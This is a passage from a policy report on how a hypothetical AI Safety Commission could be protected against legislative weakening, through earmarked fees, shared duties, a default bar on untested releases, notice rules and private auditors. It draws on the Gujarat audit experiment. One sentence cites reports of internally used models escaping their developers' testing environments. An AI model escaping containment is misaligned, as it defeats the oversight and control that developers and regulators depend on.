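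An ordinary law can lower a regulator's fees even if the regulator can spend them freely, just as Congress lowered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. If the imaginary Commission earned money only when it approved a model, it would have a reason to approve more of them. A yearly charge based on a developer's size would remove that incentive. Developers must also not be able to avoid the fee by choosing another tester, or the Commission could lose income, as Minnesota's auditor did when counties hired private firms.

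### The same duty in several hands

If several bodies hold the same duty, the others can still act when a legislature takes it from one. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* proposes this for AI, borrowing the engineering idea that a system should keep working when a part breaks. It suggests restoring Congress's own technical experts and creating a federally funded network to help state attorneys general examine AI products. The essay would base the network at the FTC, which seems a poor choice after *Slaughter*.

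Giving the same power to two bodies protects it best when they are unlikely to lose it together. Suppose, for illustration, that two bodies can each demand tests of a model, and each has a 30 per cent chance of losing that power within ten years. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both lose it is 9 per cent. If the same hostile majority controls both bodies, it will probably strip them together, and the chance rises towards 30 per cent. A second office in the same federal department therefore adds little protection. Pairing a federal office with a state office adds more because they answer to different voters, although Congress can still remove the state office's power by preemption.

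The rules must also cover disagreements between the bodies. Developers will go to the more lenient body if they need approval from only one, and may wait twice as long if they need it from both. Proposition 24 handles this by letting both the agency and the attorney general enforce the law but forbidding them to penalise a business twice for the same violation. The agency must also suspend a case if the attorney general asks to take it over, so an attorney general who then did little could stop the agency from acting.

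Asterisk accepts that dispersed power can slow a future government trying to carry out good policy. It also expects Republicans to resist giving regulators more help to bring lawsuits, and thinks the network would probably need Democrats to hold the presidency and at least one house of Congress.

### Barring untested releases by default

Most ways of weakening a regulator help developers, because untested models can then go on sale. A default rule can reverse this incentive by barring the release of any covered model unless a qualified body has tested it. If the legislature abolished the Commission, moved testing to an unqualified ministry or dismissed the testers, releases would stop, and developers would have a strong reason to demand a working tester.

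The nearest published proposal, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, applies to the government's own use of AI. Congress would ban the use of AI in sensitive areas, which might include criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless it had approved the particular system by law. It would exempt low-risk systems and testing, and penalise officials who deliberately broke the ban. Extending the idea to private releases is this report's inference, although the pause in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would work similarly.

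American drug regulation suggests how companies might respond to needing a regulator's approval. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so slow reviews cost the company money. In 1992 the drug industry accepted fees that paid for more reviewers. But Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and companies negotiate over review times before each renewal. The approval requirement gave companies a reason to fund the regulator and to press it for faster reviews.

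The rule would work badly for an AI regulator if an ordinary political deadlock stopped the Commission from functioning, because this could halt every release, including updates that fixed security faults. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers, described in Asterisk, takes a milder approach. It lets a worker go to federal court if the Labor Department does not decide their complaint within 180 days. Similarly, a developer whose test results were overdue could ask a court to order a decision, but would not automatically gain permission to release.

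The rule's weakest point is the person who gives approval. An agency head chosen to help the industry could approve every model within a day, and the law would count those models as tested. A bar on release also does not cover models that a developer uses internally. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which such models escaped their developers' testing environments.

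### Notice and reasons before a transfer

A founding law could require ninety days' notice before any of the Commission's duties moved to another body, along with a published comparison of that body and the Commission. That such notice would help is an inference from cases such as New Zealand's, where about two weeks of criticism were enough to defeat the water clause.

A rule requiring notice and reasons before a duty is transferred would work best against ministers, because a court could cancel a transfer that skipped a step required by statute. But the legislature could repeal the rule in the same bill that moved the duty. A constitution could hold the legislature to the notice period, though giving reasons might still become a formality. For example, California legislators who amend an initiative commonly declare that the change furthers its purposes. Such a declaration is useful only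 if judges check it, as they did in *Amwest*.

### Private auditors after *Slaughter*

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that the ruling makes licensed private auditors, or independent verification organizations, more attractive. A president can dismiss a commissioner by letter, but removing a licensed auditor could require a formal process. A long licence would also give politicians fewer occasions to interfere.

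Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, also thinks that outside experts could help the public judge the government's claims about a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them from everyone. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Independent test results would have helped Congress and outside researchers check both sides' accounts.

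Private employment might protect individual testers as well. In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, Mukunda (2026) describes a policy that would let the administration remove dismissal protections from 50,000 career officials, unless the courts stop it. A government scientist could then lose her job for finding a favoured company's model unsafe. Mukunda still wants an expert public agency and urges AI companies to support one, because they can plan around strict rules more easily than around rules that change with each president.

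In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes separating the measurement of a model's dangers from decisions about how to respond. Accredited private testers would measure the dangers, CAISI would check their methods, and elected or accountable officials would decide whether to fine a developer or halt a model. States and Congress could use the same findings even if the President ignored them. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such policies.

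Under Freedman's plan, testers' independence would depend on the independence of whoever accredits them. He expects a tester that loses its independence to lose its accreditation, but CAISI's leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. A secretary who disliked strict testers could have their accreditation withdrawn, and one who wanted quick releases could accredit lenient competitors. Long licences and a right of appeal would slow such interference, but would also make a bad tester harder to remove.

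#### The delegation objection

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier raises a constitutional objection to giving private auditors too much power. Congress may use private bodies to help regulate an industry, but a public official must keep control over decisions that bind unwilling companies. His main example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can expel them. A federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case.

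Frazier also doubts that a private regulator would stay independent, because of the history of securities regulation. The SEC at first left most decisions to the industry's own bodies and kept its powers in reserve. Congress gave it much more control in 1975, after self-regulation had shown gaps. Frazier thinks a private AI regulator would face the same dilemma. Too little public control would invite a constitutional challenge, while more control would bring back the delays and political supervision that private regulation was meant to avoid.

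Under one proposal, different private evaluators would handle different risks, each supervised by an existing agency. An evaluator of cybersecurity risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and an evaluator of biological risks to the health department. Public bodies would still decide on licences and sanctions.

Frazier and Freedman therefore agree that private bodies should not decide whether to punish a developer. The delegation objection is weak against an auditor that only publishes measurements. It is much stronger if the law bars release without an auditor's certificate, because the auditor's refusal keeps a product off the market. Adding the default rule to a system of private auditors could raise this stronger objection, unless a public official quickly reviewed each refusal.

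#### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, India, many polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors, who sent their readings to the state's environmental regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. Roughly half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

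Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particle pollution, when the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories.

Wilf-Townsend cites this experiment as a warning about badly designed AI audits. Under the June draft, developers would hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The draft's licensing rules add a safeguard, but revoking a licence helps only after someone notices that the auditor is too lenient. The Gujarat results support a stronger arrangement in which a public body assigns auditors, pays them from a common fund and repeats some of their tests.

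The comparison with AI auditing has limits. The experiment changed several rules at once, so the overall results do not show how much each change contributed. AI audits may also be harder to check, because experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, whereas a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. And there may be only a few qualified AI auditors and a few large developers, so an auditor who has to work with the same developer repeatedly may hesitate to offend it, even if someone else assigns the audits.

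Gujarat's system also depended on a public regulator, so private auditors do not remove the need for one. Moving compulsory testing from the Commission to private firms would itself be a reassignment. If the firms did all the tests for ten years, the Commission might no longer have staff able to check their work.

### The imaginary commission, route by route

Suppose 51 of 100 legislators want to weaken an imaginary AI Safety Commission. The table compares the predicted results for three versions of its founding law. The first is a plain statute. The second adds fees the Commission can spend, a ban on untested releases, minimum requirements for all testers, advance notice of transfers, and auditors whom the Commission assigns. The third is a state version, created by ballot initiative, with the same devices and a clause that allows only amendments that further the law's purposes.

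| Route | Plain statute | Statute with devices | State initiative with devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | 51 votes close the Commission, and untested releases continue | 51 votes close it, but releases stop unless the same majority lifts the bar | Voters would almost certainly have to agree |
| Reassignment | 51 votes move testing to the trade ministry | The majority must also repeal the tester's minimum conditions | A court asks whether the move furthers the law's purposes |
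| Making testing optional | 51 votes change "must" to "may" | The majority must openly permit untested releases | A court would probably strike the change down, as in *Amwest* |
| Cutting money or staff | One line in the budget is enough | Fees pay for testing until a new law caps them | The legislature can cap the fees only if a court accepts that this furthers the purposes |
| Replacing the head | The new head never orders a halt | The new head can approve every model, though auditors' findings may expose this | The same, unless the initiative protects the head from dismissal |
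| Preemption | Does not apply to a national body | Does not apply to a national body | Congress can end the work |

The devices in the second version never raise the number of votes needed above 51. They mainly remove ways to end the tests without drawing attention. A majority can no longer stop the tests by changing one word or cutting one budget line without also stopping releases. To stop only the tests, it has to pass a law that visibly allows untested models onto the market, and some legislators may be unwilling to vote for that. If all 51 are willing, they can repeal every device in a single bill.

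Replacing the head remains the easiest way around these protections. A new head could accept each developer's own results as a test, and releases would continue while the Commission kept its duty, fees and staff. If the law specified the minimum each test must include, a court could see what the head had skipped. But a head who ran every required test and then judged every risk acceptable would be using lawful discretion, and none of the devices would stop her.

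A ballot initiative makes four of the six routes harder, but it is possible only in a state that allows initiatives and only if a campaign can win the vote. It also protects only a state regulator, which makes it most vulnerable to federal preemption while Congress is considering limits on state AI laws.

### Keeping up with the technology

Opponents of these devices can reasonably object that nobody knows what AI testing should involve in ten years, so a protected duty might force the Commission to keep running useless tests. The devices could also protect a captured regulator, meaning one that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

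The best approach is to protect the purpose of the work and leave the methods open. The law could require the Commission to find out whether a model might seriously help someone make a biological weapon, without specifying a test or a computing threshold. The Commission could then change its methods, and extend or narrow the range of models it covers, after publishing its reasons.

Scheduled reviews could deal with larger changes. Every three years, an outside panel might examine whether the Commission's tests still found serious dangers and whether another body could do the work better. The duty would continue until the legislature acted, unlike the centre's duties under the June draft. The law could allow a transfer if the panel found the new holder at least as capable and independent as the Commission. Such a rule would probably have permitted the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission.

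This answer has two drawbacks. First, judges who share Justice Gorsuch's concern about broad delegations may reject a law that gives the Commission only a general purpose. Second, a purpose can contain several aims. Proposition 24 says that the law should "adjust to technological changes" and strengthen privacy, but also that officials should consider the effect on business and innovation. Both supporters and opponents of the automated-decision rules could therefore claim to be following it.

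Reviews do not prevent capture either. Someone has to choose the panel, and many people who understand advanced models work for developers or receive money from them. Each review would give lobbyists another chance to exert influence, and AI can change a lot in three years.

California's rule at least lets legislators strengthen an initiative's protections, but not weaken them, without returning to the voters. A court then has to decide which of the two an amendment does. That was fairly easy in *Amwest*, where the legislature had removed a whole class of insurance from the Commissioner's control. It would be much harder if a legislature replaced testing before release with continuous monitoring afterwards. The judge would need technical advice on which method worked better, and the obvious adviser would be the Commission whose work was in dispute.
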